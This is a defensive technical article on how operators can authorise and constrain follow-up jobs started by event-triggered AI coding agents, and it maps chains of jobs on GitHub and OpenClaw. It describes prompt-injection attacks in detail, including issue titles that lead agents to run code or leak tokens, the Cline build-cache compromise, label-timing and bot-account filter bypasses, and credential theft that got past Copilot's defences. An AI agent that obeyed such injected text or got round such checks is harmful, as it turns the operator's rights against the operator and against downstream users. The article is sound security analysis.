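# Authorising and constraining follow-up tasks started by event-triggered AI agents

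## What follow-up tasks are and why outside events make them risky

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web client, so that its output can change things outside the conversation. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it text, carries out its tool calls and enforces any limits. A job is one run of an agent from start to exit, with its own instructions, tools and credentials. In the most familiar setup, a person types a request, the job runs, and the same person looks at the result.

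Many agent jobs now start without anyone typing a request. The event that starts such a job is called a trigger, and it can be a clock time, a web request, an incoming email, or a new issue (a bug report or suggestion) on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) describes jobs that start on a schedule, from a web request or from a GitHub event. In one example, the agent takes the top bug from a team's list at 2 a.m. every day, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request, which is a proposed change for others to review. Those jobs run on Anthropic's servers, but triggers can also start jobs on a user's own machine. OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent whose control program stays running on the user's computer, can start an agent run there when a web request reaches its address or an email arrives in a linked Gmail inbox.

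The payload is the content that arrives with the trigger, such as an issue's title and text. The operator set up the agent and owns the host, the machine on which the jobs run. The triggering party caused the event, and may be a stranger with no rights on that machine. A follow-up task is any later job or program run caused by an earlier job, whether or not anyone intended it. A chain is the first job and all the follow-up tasks that result from it. An operator who lets outside events start jobs must decide who authorises the follow-up tasks, what rights those tasks get, how far a chain may run and how to protect the host.

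The practice is common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in automated software pipelines, reports a GitHub code search from September 2026 that returned about 30,300 workflow files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 referring to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 referring to Google's Gemini action. A workflow file tells GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, which events should start which steps. These counts don't show how many of the workflows respond to strangers without a maintainer's approval. GitHub runs such workflows on its own machines by default, so the counts also don't measure how many workstations are exposed, and that number is unknown.

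### What a job can reach on the host

According to OpenClaw's security documentation, its agent can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and, if the user has connected a messaging account, send messages to anyone. By default, the agent's commands run on the host without an approval prompt. The user has to switch on a sandbox, which is an enforced boundary on what a process can read, write, run and contact. The developers call the missing prompt a deliberate choice for a machine with one trusted operator, and it was still the default in September 2026.

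Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks more often. In manual mode, it requests permission before its file tools read or write outside the folder where it started. But Anthropic describes this boundary as only a permission prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* also warns staff that the program comes with no file restrictions configured, so an approved action can reach protected university data or authentication keys. A developer's account tends to hold SSH keys that log in to other machines, tokens for publishing packages, and the source code of unrelated projects. Anthropic explains that file restrictions alone are not enough because a compromised agent could send the SSH keys out if nothing restricts the network.

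Permission prompts also depend on someone being there to answer them. A harness that reaches a prompt overnight can wait, refuse, or proceed under a rule the operator wrote beforehand. An operator who wants the work finished by morning has a reason to prefer the rule.

### Four ways one job leads to another

In the simplest link, a job starts a child agent directly. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* describes background runs that an existing run starts. Each has its own session and, by default, reports its results to the run that started it. Operators can allow children to start their own children. Because the harness starts each child, it can identify the parent run, and the user can open a list of child runs from the parent conversation.

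An agent can schedule a follow-up task by writing an entry into a scheduler, then exit. OpenClaw keeps these entries in a database on disk, so they survive a restart, and its developers caution that the agent's scheduling tool can create jobs that "keep running after the original chat/task ends". An entry can set a job to run at a given time, at an interval, or when a watched command finishes. An isolated scheduled run starts in a fresh session, with the stored instruction but without the conversation that led to it. Someone who reads that instruction later may be unable to tell whether its wording came from the operator or from an email the first job was reading. As a partial safeguard, OpenClaw denies the scheduling tool to every sender except the owner in runs started by a chat message, whatever the configuration.

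When a job adds a label to an issue, pushes code or opens a pull request, it may start another workflow. Whether that workflow runs can depend on an easily overlooked detail, the credential the job used. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* gives two nearly identical workflows that add the label "triage" to each new issue. One uses a personal access token, a credential that stands for a user's account, and its label starts every workflow set to run when a label is added. The other uses `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the credential GitHub issues to a workflow run, and its label starts none.

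GitHub made that rule to stop workflows from accidentally triggering each other in a loop, and it has exceptions. Explicit requests to start a workflow always go through. A pull request that a workflow opens or updates with `GITHUB_TOKEN` also creates new runs, but they wait until someone with write access approves them. An agent on a workstation works outside GitHub Actions and usually has a different credential, so the operator shouldn't rely on the rule.

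People also build chains of this kind on purpose. *Introducing GitHub Agentic Workflows*, a Microsoft Research talk by Lara and de Halleux, presents one that begins with a scheduled agent looking for duplicate code. A developer reads its report and, if the findings are good, starts a second agent that turns the report into work items. A third agent, IssueMonster, assigns any issue labelled "cookie" to GitHub's Copilot, which writes the code while a developer comments. People are involved at several points, but IssueMonster responds to the label automatically, so anyone or anything able to add the label can put a coding agent to work.

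**The first job can write a file or cache entry that another program runs later.** The job starts nothing itself and has ended by the time the other program runs. For example, the next build may run a changed test script, or Git may run a hook, which is a script it runs automatically at moments such as a commit. A later build may also unpack an altered entry from a shared cache, a route used in the February 2026 compromise of the coding agent Cline. The same problem arises with the text files that agents load as instructions. In OpenClaw, a change to a skill file, which describes how to do a task, can take effect on the agent's next turn, and the developers advise users to treat skill folders as trusted code.

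I think this last kind is the hardest to govern in any harness, because often nobody intended it. There is no start command or schedule entry to check, and unless someone watches the file system, no record connects the second run to the first.

### How a stranger comes to use the operator's rights

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that makes it follow instructions from someone other than the operator. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Security people call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no direct access to the system and only writes something it will process.

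Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection, a comparable weakness in databases, by using queries that keep commands and data apart. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. The model receives one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can reduce the risk by training a model to prioritise the operator's instructions or by marking outside text as data, and Isbarov and colleagues describe leading models as increasingly resistant to commands in the text of a pull request or issue. But these measures don't guarantee that a model will ignore injected commands. David C advises assuming that some injections will succeed, and that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

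The important choice is therefore which tools and rights to give the agent. The standard guide, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), sets out eight design principles. One is least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage an error or accident can do. It also means that fewer privileged programs interact, which makes misuse less likely, and that investigators have fewer programs to audit when misuse occurs. Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because the operator grants rights before anyone knows which steps the model will take. Labelling an issue requires few rights, but an agent that might also have to reproduce the bug needs a shell. If the operator makes both tasks part of the same job, the agent has a shell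 for every issue.

The other old idea explains how a program's rights end up serving the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. To let the compiler record usage statistics, the company gave it the right to write files in its own directory, which also held the billing file. A customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler wrote to it, and the company lost its billing data.

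Hardy found a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler couldn't refuse files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to name them. It could check for the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when written and became wrong when the company gave the compiler an extra right. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the company, with no way to state which one it was using for a given request. Hardy favoured using capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer would then have to supply a capability for the output file, and couldn't supply one for the billing file without already having it.

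*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content gains the authority of the person who delegated the task. This variant is worse in one way, because any sentence in an agent's payload might work as an instruction, whereas the customer in Hardy's example could only supply a file name. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

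An outside trigger creates the conditions for this problem without any clever work by an attacker. The operator grants the agent its rights during setup, and whoever triggers it later supplies the text and chooses the moment. In a typed session, the person making the request is normally the one whose rights the agent uses, so hostile text has to arrive in something that person told the agent to read. With an outside trigger, the hostile text can be the request itself. OpenClaw's developers note that when several people can message one agent, each of them can steer the same set of permissions. If the trigger is a public issue tracker, anyone with an account can do so. The developers also treat webhook payloads as untrusted even when the operator owns the system that delivers them, since the mail or document inside may have come from anyone.

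The first job reads the stranger's words, and the follow-up task reads what the first job wrote. A sentence from the issue can then look like an instruction from the operator's own agent, and the follow-up task has no evidence otherwise unless the harness passes along where the sentence came from.

David C relays a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule would give a job that reads a stranger's issue only the stranger's rights, so it could post a comment but do nothing on the host. A triage agent with only those rights couldn't reproduce or fix a bug, so most of the design work is deciding which rights to restore, which jobs should get them, and who can authorise this.

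### One issue and four jobs

Suppose the maintainer of a public program that converts image files runs an agent on a workstation. The maintainer also uses that machine for daily work, under the same account, and its disk holds their usual keys and tokens. A stranger opens an issue saying that the converter crashes on certain files, and includes a short script that they say reproduces the crash.

| Job | What it does | How it comes to run |
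|---|---|---|
| A, triage | Reads the issue, looks for duplicates, replies and adds a label | The new issue triggers it |
| B, reproduction | Runs the reporter's script to see whether the crash occurs | A starts it as a child agent |
| C, fix | Writes a correction on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code alone | A's label "confirmed" triggers it |
| D, re-check | Looks at the issue again and repeats the test at 02:00 | A puts it in the scheduler |

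Job A already has what Willison named the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, in this case a public reply. An attacker could try to exploit this combination by injecting instructions into the issue's text.

Job B is dangerous even without injection, because its purpose is to run a stranger's code. A model that no text could mislead would still run that code, with whatever rights the operator had given the job. The risk in job C is less obvious. It produces code that the maintainer may later merge and build, and its information about the bug comes from the stranger through A and B. Job D runs while the maintainer is asleep, and a reporter can edit an issue after posting it, so the text D reads at 02:00 may differ from the text A read in the afternoon.

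If the reporter is honest, the maintainer wakes up to a tested fix. If the reporter is dishonest, the script that B ran could have left a Git hook in the project folder. The hook would then run under the maintainer's own account when the maintainer next commits, even if the commit is unrelated. That run is also a follow-up task, but it has no letter in the table because nobody planned it.

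## Mapping every job an outside event can lead to

The Git hook in that example would never appear on a list of jobs the maintainer planned. To find such runs in advance, an operator can draw a map of the whole chain before building anything. The map has to rest on what each job could do, whatever its instructions tell it to do. A table with one row per job is enough, and the operator can fill it in like this:

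1. List every trigger and the least trusted person who can cause it, for example anyone with a GitHub account. Note separately whose text the job will read.
2. For each job, list everything it can write, change or send.
3. For each of those places, list the programs and later jobs that read it.
4. Write down whose rights each reader has when it runs.
5. Give each reader its own row, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until no new rows appear.
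6. Mark every path from a stranger's text to a job with more rights than the stranger has. The job at the end of that path is a follow-up task that needs an authoriser, meaning a person, or a rule that a person wrote beforehand, that decides whether it may run on that material.

Step 1 has two parts because one person may cause the event while another wrote the text the job reads. For example, a clock starts a nightly job, but if the job reads new issues, its input comes from strangers. Filters on the trigger can limit who causes the event without limiting who writes the text.

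Step 2 needs the most care. The operator should base the list on the job's tools, its account on the machine and its credentials, not just its instructions, because a job told only to add labels can write much more if it has a shell. The list should cover comments, branches, files, scheduler entries, shared caches and the text files that agents load as instructions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a compromised code library wrote such a file and OpenAI's Codex followed it as trusted guidance. If the job can contact the network, the list should also cover any credential it can read, because a copied credential may work from anywhere.

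Step 6 compares a job's access with the stranger's, not with the previous job's. Each job may have only slightly more access than the one before it, and nobody would object to any single increase, but the last job may still hold a key that the stranger should never be able to use.

It also helps to work backwards from the few jobs that hold valuable credentials. For each one, the operator can list every file, cache entry and message it takes in, then check who else could have written them. In the Cline compromise, this would have been quicker than working forwards.

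### How a build cache joined two jobs at Cline

Developers install Cline as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a GitHub Actions workflow in which Anthropic's Claude analysed and responded to each new issue. Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline's account of the incident, explains that any GitHub user could start this workflow by opening an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands. The workflow also copied the issue's title straight into Claude's instructions, so an attacker could write a title that led Claude to run the attacker's code.

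The job's own permissions looked limited. Its GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't push code, and the job ran on a temporary machine. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, notes in *Clinejection* (2026) that the only secret directly exposed was the key for Anthropic's service. Someone reviewing this job alone could have concluded that a successful attack would only add to Cline's bill for model usage and leave a few strange comments.

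But the job could also write to the repository's build cache. Software projects depend on code from many other projects, and downloading it all for every build is slow, so one build saves the downloaded folder in the cache under a name called a key. A later build computes the same key and, if it finds an entry, unpacks that folder instead of downloading the code again.

Cline's nightly release job made the key for its saved folder from the operating system's name and a hash, or fingerprint, of the lock file, which lists the exact version of each dependency. The key doesn't depend on the folder's contents, so a folder of altered code can be saved under the same key as a genuine one.

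The key doesn't identify the job that saved the entry, either. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, runs share caches by branch or tag, regardless of workflow or job. Cline's triage job and nightly release job both ran on the default branch, the main line of the code, so they shared one set of entries. A workflow has this access even if its file never mentions caching, so a reviewer could easily read the triage file and miss the link. The nightly release file named its cache entries explicitly. Jobs on other branches could also read the shared entries, because a job that finds no match on its own branch looks on the default branch next.

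Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes older entries when a repository's cache outgrows its size limit. A job that could add enough data could therefore force out a genuine entry that the release job uses and put a false one in its place. Until 20 November 2025, GitHub made these deletions only once every 24 hours, which Khan says made the attack much harder. It then began deleting entries immediately, a month before Cline added its triage job. An operator therefore has to revisit the map when the platform changes, even if the jobs stay the same.

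At about 02:00 UTC, the nightly release job would restore whatever files were stored under its cache keys. If the triage job had left altered files there, they could then run code inside the release job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline. The triage job didn't need to start the release job or hold those credentials itself.

Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but the nightly credentials could also publish production versions. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for editor extensions, tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single extension. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for its nightly and production versions. When filling in step 4, an operator has to find out what a credential can do, since it may allow more than its name implies.

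| Job | Who or what starts it | What it can write or send | What reads that, and with which rights | Authoriser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue triage | Anyone with a GitHub account | Comments, labels and the default branch's cache | The nightly release, with credentials that can also publish production versions | **Missing:** nobody decided that triage could supply files to a release |
| Nightly release | A clock, at about 02:00 UTC | New packages, and its credentials if hostile code runs | The package registries, and anyone who receives the credentials | **Missing:** the approval rule covered only production releases |
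| Publication from outside | Anyone with a copied token | A new version of Cline on npm | Installers on users' machines, with each user's rights | **Missing:** the token alone was enough |

The maintainers had authorised the nightly job to run on a schedule, but that didn't cover running it on files a stranger could have supplied through the triage job.

Khan's *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024) had already described this kind of link, in which an attacker uses a cache to move from one workflow to another. Khan had been building a tool to find workflows that run strangers' code, and had at first treated those with a read-only token and no secrets as false alarms. In December 2024, attackers used the technique against Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library. Houwing's *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (2026) recounts how they used a pull request to run code in the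 project's build and alter the cache. The project's own release workflow then restored the altered files and built two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner.

No AI agent was involved at Ultralytics. Cline's agent gave attackers an easier way in, because they could get code to run just by writing an issue. Rizwan concludes that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted input amounts to giving every GitHub user a shell. So if a job has a shell and reads a stranger's text, the operator should fill in its row of the map as though the stranger were typing the commands.

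### From the first report to the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published the details on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began replacing its credentials.

When Cline's staff replaced the npm credentials, they deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They then checked npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token was of a kind or in a place that the page didn't cover. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the earlier tokens.

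At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only addition was an installation script that installed OpenClaw. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the unauthorised one at 11:30, about eight hours after its release, according to the advisory reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026).

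Neither Cline's post-mortem nor its advisory gives a download count. The figure of about 4,000 comes from a less direct source, Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026), published by the security company StepSecurity, whose monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The advisory rates the incident as low severity, and Rizwan stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate software. Likhith considers it dangerous to install without consent because of how much of the machine it can reach. The person with the token chose what to put in the package and could have chosen something much worse.

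How that person got the token is less certain. Khan found failures in Cline's nightly workflows between 31 January and 3 February that matched traces left by his own public tool for testing cache attacks. He called the triage job "the most obvious path" but said it was unclear whether the attacker had started there.

Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) names the triage job as the entry point. Bargury recovered a hostile issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. It was opened on 28 January, with a title modelled on Khan's tests. This is good evidence that someone attacked the triage job before Khan's public disclosure, but it doesn't establish that the issue led to the stolen token, because Bargury couldn't recover the script the issue pointed to. Bargury also dates the theft to 03:51 UTC, the minute the issue appeared. That is too early if the credentials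 leaked through the nightly job, which wouldn't have run again until about 02:00 the next day.

### Which links the repairs removed

Cline's repairs correspond to different parts of the map. It deleted the triage workflows, which removed the first row, and said that any future automation of this kind would be read-only and have no shell. It also stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, which would have broken the path even if a vulnerable triage job were still running. It replaced long-lived npm tokens with publication through GitHub Actions, so there is no standing token to copy. Staff must now test a revoked credential to confirm that it no longer works. Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate package and publisher, which would leave the path open but reduce what an attacker could do at the end of it.

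GitHub changed the cache four months after the incident. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (26 June 2026), a job now gets read-only access to the default branch's cache if someone other than a repository collaborator can trigger it. A job like Cline's triage could still restore entries from that cache but not save any.

This rule depends on the event that starts the job, not on what the job reads. Scheduled jobs keep full access to the cache, so an agent that reads strangers' issues every night can still write to the default branch's cache, even though its input is no more trustworthy than that of Cline's triage job. An operator who records only the trigger in step 1 would miss this.

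In September, GitHub added a `cache-mode` setting, which Gooding's *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (2026) describes as a least-privilege control on the cache. In November, Worty and Madder reported in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026) that they had found a similar path in OpenAI's Codex repository, from an issue-labelling agent through a cache to the release pipeline.

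Jobs outside GitHub can share caches too. Buildkite, a build service that also runs jobs on customers' own machines, lets every job in a cluster share cache entries by default. Administrators can set policies to restrict this, for example to keep a stranger's pull request from supplying files to a release build. An operator using such a service must check its sharing rules before filling in step 3.

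### The map for the image converter

The maintainer of the image converter can now map jobs A to D. We assume the agent still has a shell and no sandbox, so every job runs with the rights of the maintainer's account. The table lists the most important links, including the Git hook.

| Job | Who or what can cause it | What it takes in from the stranger | What it can write | What that can lead to, and who authorises it |
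|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, triage | Anyone with a GitHub account | The issue's text and script | Replies, labels, instructions for B and scheduler entries | B, C and D: **missing** |
| B, reproduction | A | The script, which it runs | Test results and project files, including Git hooks | C, and the maintainer's next commit or build: **missing** |
| C, fix | Anyone or anything able to add the label "confirmed" | The issue, and what A and B wrote about it | A branch containing new code | Merging the code: the maintainer. Running tests on it first: **missing** |
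| D, re-check | The clock, using an entry A wrote | The issue and script as they stand at 02:00 | Test results, project files, labels and scheduler entries | C, another run of D, and the maintainer's next commit or build: **missing** |
| Git hook, unplanned | The maintainer, by making a commit | Anything the script left behind | Any file the maintainer can change | Other programs the maintainer runs: **missing** |

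The fourth column lists what the jobs would normally write, plus the hook. With a shell, each job can change any file that the maintainer can. A hostile issue could therefore reach the maintainer's other programs through job A, without job B ever running the script. Triage needs to read an issue, reply and add a label, and the map shows how much of the risk comes from also giving it a shell.

Besides the image converter, the files in question can include the local caches of downloaded dependencies kept by package managers such as npm and Gradle, which may serve several projects under the same account. If B's script can alter these caches, the next affected build could belong to a project unrelated to the issue. The jobs at Cline were linked in the same way, but here both jobs are on one workstation.

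Job C's trigger is ambiguous because either the maintainer or A can add the "confirmed" label. If the maintainer reads the issue and adds the label by hand, it can count as permission to write a fix, but if A adds it, it only means that a model decided the issue was confirmed after reading the stranger's text. C starts the same way in both cases unless the harness checks who added the label.

Job D makes the map circular because it can write another scheduler entry that starts D. The mapping procedure still ends, since another run of the same job doesn't need a new row, but the actual chain of jobs may not end. Nothing in the table limits how many times D can run.

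The maintainer makes only one authorisation decision, which is whether to merge C's code. By then, B has run the stranger's script, the tests may have run C's code, and a hook may have run during an unrelated commit. Reviewing the proposed change can keep bad code out of the converter, but it can't undo those runs.

For B, C and D, the maintainer can decide who should give permission and on what evidence. No permission would be useful for the Git hook, because the maintainer never wanted a stranger's script to install one. The maintainer should instead remove that link by preventing B from writing to the folder where Git looks for hooks.

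## Checking who started the first job and what the event may tell it

A stranger's text enters the image converter's chain through job A, so the first check belongs there. Suppose the maintainer has set up GitHub to send a web request to the workstation whenever someone opens an issue. The harness that receives the request has to check whether GitHub sent it, and then separately whether the person who opened the issue may start a job. The second check is needed because GitHub also sends requests for issues opened by attackers. The hostile issue at Cline, for example, was a genuine GitHub event.

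### Checking that the event is genuine

A bearer token is a secret string that the caller sends with each request, and anyone who has it can use it. OpenClaw uses one for its webhooks, the web requests that other services send it when something happens. According to OpenClaw Lab's *Webhooks*, callers must send the token in a request header. OpenClaw rejects tokens placed in the web address, which servers often write to their logs, and it slows down callers who repeatedly send wrong tokens. The guide also tells operators to use a separate token for webhooks and to keep the receiving address behind a private network or a trusted proxy.

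The harm from a stolen token depends on what it can start. OpenClaw's token can start a run under any of the operator's agents, unless the operator lists the permitted ones. The caller can also choose the model, the time limit and the recipient of the reply, so a thief could have the agent's answer sent to their own phone. Tokens for Anthropic's cloud routines are narrower. *Trigger a routine through the API* explains that each token can start only one routine and can't read anything. A thief could still start that routine with up to 65,536 characters of their own text.

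A bearer token doesn't protect the body of the request either. For that, the sender can sign the request, using a secret key that it shares with the receiver but never sends. The sender computes a keyed hash, a short code that depends on both the key and the message, and attaches it:

signature = HMAC(key, time + body)

The receiver recalculates the code from the exact bytes that arrived and refuses the request if the result differs from the code sent with it. Someone without the key can't alter the body undetected or sign a new one. GitHub can sign its webhooks this way, but its signature covers only the body and includes no timestamp.

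OpenClaw's guide describes a token check but no signature check, so an operator who wants both needs to put another program in front of OpenClaw. Writing for Hookdeck, which sells such a program, Wilson describes a gateway that verifies each service's signature and forwards only the requests that pass.

Neither a token nor a signature stops a replay, in which someone records a valid request and sends it again unchanged. If the signature covers the time, the receiver can reject any request more than a few minutes old. To catch replays within those minutes, it needs a list of the events it has already handled. The identifier on that list should come from the signed part of the request, since an attacker can change anything outside it. GitHub puts its delivery identifier in an unsigned header, so it is safer to use the repository name and issue number, which are in the signed body.

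Duplicates also occur without an attacker. A service that gets no answer in time usually sends its request again, although the first one may have worked. Many web services handle this with an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller repeats on each retry so that the receiver can recognise the duplicate. Anthropic's endpoint for starting routines doesn't support one, so a retried request starts a second session. Its documentation advises callers to retry after a server error, and a caller whose connection drops can't tell whether a session started. For the image converter, a duplicate of job A could send the reporter two replies and create two scheduler entries for job D.

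Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* says that routines started by GitHub events have hourly limits, and that the service drops any events above them. An operator who needs each event handled once should therefore store incoming events and process them from that store. If the harness marks an event as handled before starting the job, a crash between the two steps loses the job. If it marks the event afterwards, a crash can cause the job to run twice. For triage, I'd mark the event first, because a maintainer can notice an unanswered issue and start the job by hand.

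### Choosing whose events may start a job

Once the harness has verified that an event is genuine, it can filter by the person who triggered it. The common filters differ mainly in how much manual work they leave.

| Filter | Whose events start the job | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write access | People who can already change the code | Strangers' reports get no automatic service |
| Author list | Named accounts, or a group such as organisation members | The same for everyone outside the list, and someone has to maintain it |
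| Maintainer's label | Anyone's, once a maintainer has added the label | A maintainer has to read each report first |

By default, Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action both require the user who starts the agent to have write access, but both have a setting that lets anyone start it. In *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 disclosure by the company Aikido Security, Daelman calls Claude's setting extremely dangerous. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start a workflow with this setting enabled could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. For Codex, the operator would also have to weaken a second setting, which by default removes the agent's administrator rights on the machine.

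Even with the default setting, Claude Code Action's filter approved any account whose name ended in "[bot]", on the assumption that a maintainer must have installed the app behind it. RyotaK (2026) showed in *Poisoning Claude Code* that this assumption was wrong, because anyone can register a GitHub app, install it on their own repository, and use it to open an issue in someone else's public repository. One of the action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a person, but the mode for automated tasks didn't.

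The attacker could then use a prompt injection in the issue to gain write access to the repository. The action's own repository ran a vulnerable workflow, so the attacker could have altered code that other projects run. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic added the missing check four days later.

A filter can also identify the account correctly and still accept text that a stranger wrote. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes this problem in the repository for Google's Agent Development Kit. One workflow took commands only from trusted people, including the project's collaborators. Another ran a triage agent on anyone's pull request and posted its comments as `adk-bot`, a user account with collaborator rights. Text in a pull request could cause the triage agent to post a comment that began with the first workflow's command, and the filter would accept it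 because `adk-bot` was a collaborator.

Lisichkin reproduced the chain in a test project and reported it in June 2026. Google hardened the repository but paid no reward, because a maintainer would still have had to merge the attacker's code. Within days of the discovery, the project added two more workflows with the same weakness. In these, a public analysis agent could start a fix-writing agent whose job held a Google Cloud key.

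Operators can create this problem even without setting up a bot account. Anthropic notes that a routine's commits and pull requests appear under the user's own GitHub account, so a filter that accepts events from the maintainer will also accept anything the agent posts under the maintainer's name. The agent needs its own account, and the filter should block that account.

Requiring a label brings a person back into the decision, but the harness has to check who added it. Anthropic describes a routine that copies a change to another branch only when a maintainer labels the pull request. The filter it describes checks for the label but has no field for the person who applied it. GitHub's triage role lets people manage labels without being able to change code, so the label may come from someone who isn't a maintainer.

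Jha's August 2026 disclosure, *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, describes a subtler problem in Claude Code Action. The action correctly checked that the person adding the label had write access, and it ignored comments written after the label so that nobody could add new material to an approved job. But it took the label's time from the most recent event with the same label name. A collaborator with only the triage role could add a comment, then remove and reapply the label while the job was starting. That moved the cut-off, and the approved job read the new comment.

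Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity, and no fix had been confirmed as of 24 August. Jha recommends using the identity of the original event throughout the job, so that the permission can't be applied to text it doesn't cover. RyotaK had earlier found that an attacker with a token for editing issues could change a trusted user's issue after the trigger but before the agent read it. Anthropic responded by filtering out anything edited after the trigger.

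A maintainer may also approve text without seeing all of it. In a GitHub Copilot case from April 2026, the attacker hid instructions in an HTML comment. GitHub doesn't display these comments on the issue page, but the agent can read them. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* notes that the victim had to assign the issue to Copilot by hand. A harness that relies on a label should therefore show the maintainer the raw text, or remove the hidden parts before the agent reads the issue.

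### Marking the payload as untrusted

A public project usually wants reports from strangers, so some hostile text will pass the filter. The harness can mark text from strangers as outside material before giving it to the model. OpenClaw does this by default for webhook content, wrapping it in what its documentation calls safety boundaries. Operators can turn the wrapper off for a particular webhook with the `allowUnsafeExternalContent` setting. OpenClaw Lab describes this setting as dangerous and suitable only for trusted internal sources, but even an internal source can contain text written by a stranger.

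The wrapper can make attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out, because the model still reads the wrapper and the payload as one piece of text. If the model follows an instruction inside the wrapper, the resulting tool calls have the same permissions as any others.

Ordinary precautions against code injection don't solve this either. Anthropic's routines receive the caller's text as a literal string, so the service doesn't parse it for settings or commands, but the model still reads it. Daelman found a similar gap in the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Its workflow passed the issue's title and body through environment variables, which kept the shell from running them as commands, but the text still went into the model's prompt. Instructions hidden in an issue could therefore make the agent write its own access keys into the public issue. Aikido tested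 this on a private copy, and Google fixed it within four days of the report. Daelman says the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies.

In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed a related group of attacks under the name Comment and Control. Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University used issues, comments and pull request titles to make three agents reveal credentials: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Google responded by adding more warnings to the model's instructions, and Anthropic blocked one command. SecurityWeek reports that, according to Guan, both companies' agents kept the broad access that made the attacks possible.

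Copilot had three further defences outside the model, and Guan got past all of them. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's account, explains why they failed. GitHub had removed secrets from the agent's shell but not from other programs running alongside it. Its scanner for leaked keys missed encoded keys, and its firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub, where the attacker collected them. GitHub called the exposure a known limitation of the design.

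### What happened in live workflows

Those disclosures show that attacks can work, but not how often or against which models. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test this in live GitHub workflows instead of simulated ones. For each run, it creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, opens a pull request or issue containing the attack, and lets GitHub start the job. It then checks the outcome, such as whether a token appeared in a public comment. For attacks meant to produce a misleading code review, a Gemini model judged the result and the researchers read every verdict.

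The researchers tried eleven named attacks on five workflows using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow, but of the 23 combinations that did apply, 15 succeeded against at least one model. Each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The researchers repeated each test five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result.

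The workflows were mostly the providers' published examples, but the researchers changed the trigger in Google's so that outsiders' pull requests could reach repository secrets. Google documents that option with a security warning, and the theft of Gemini's key did not happen under its default setup.

The outcome depended heavily on where the attacker put the instructions. One place was the description of a pull request or the body of an issue, which the agent receives as material for its task. The other was a configuration file such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md`, where a project normally keeps standing instructions for agents. To review a pull request, the workflow downloads the proposed version of the project, including any such file the contributor has added. The harness then loads that file as the operator's guidance, even though nobody has accepted the contribution.

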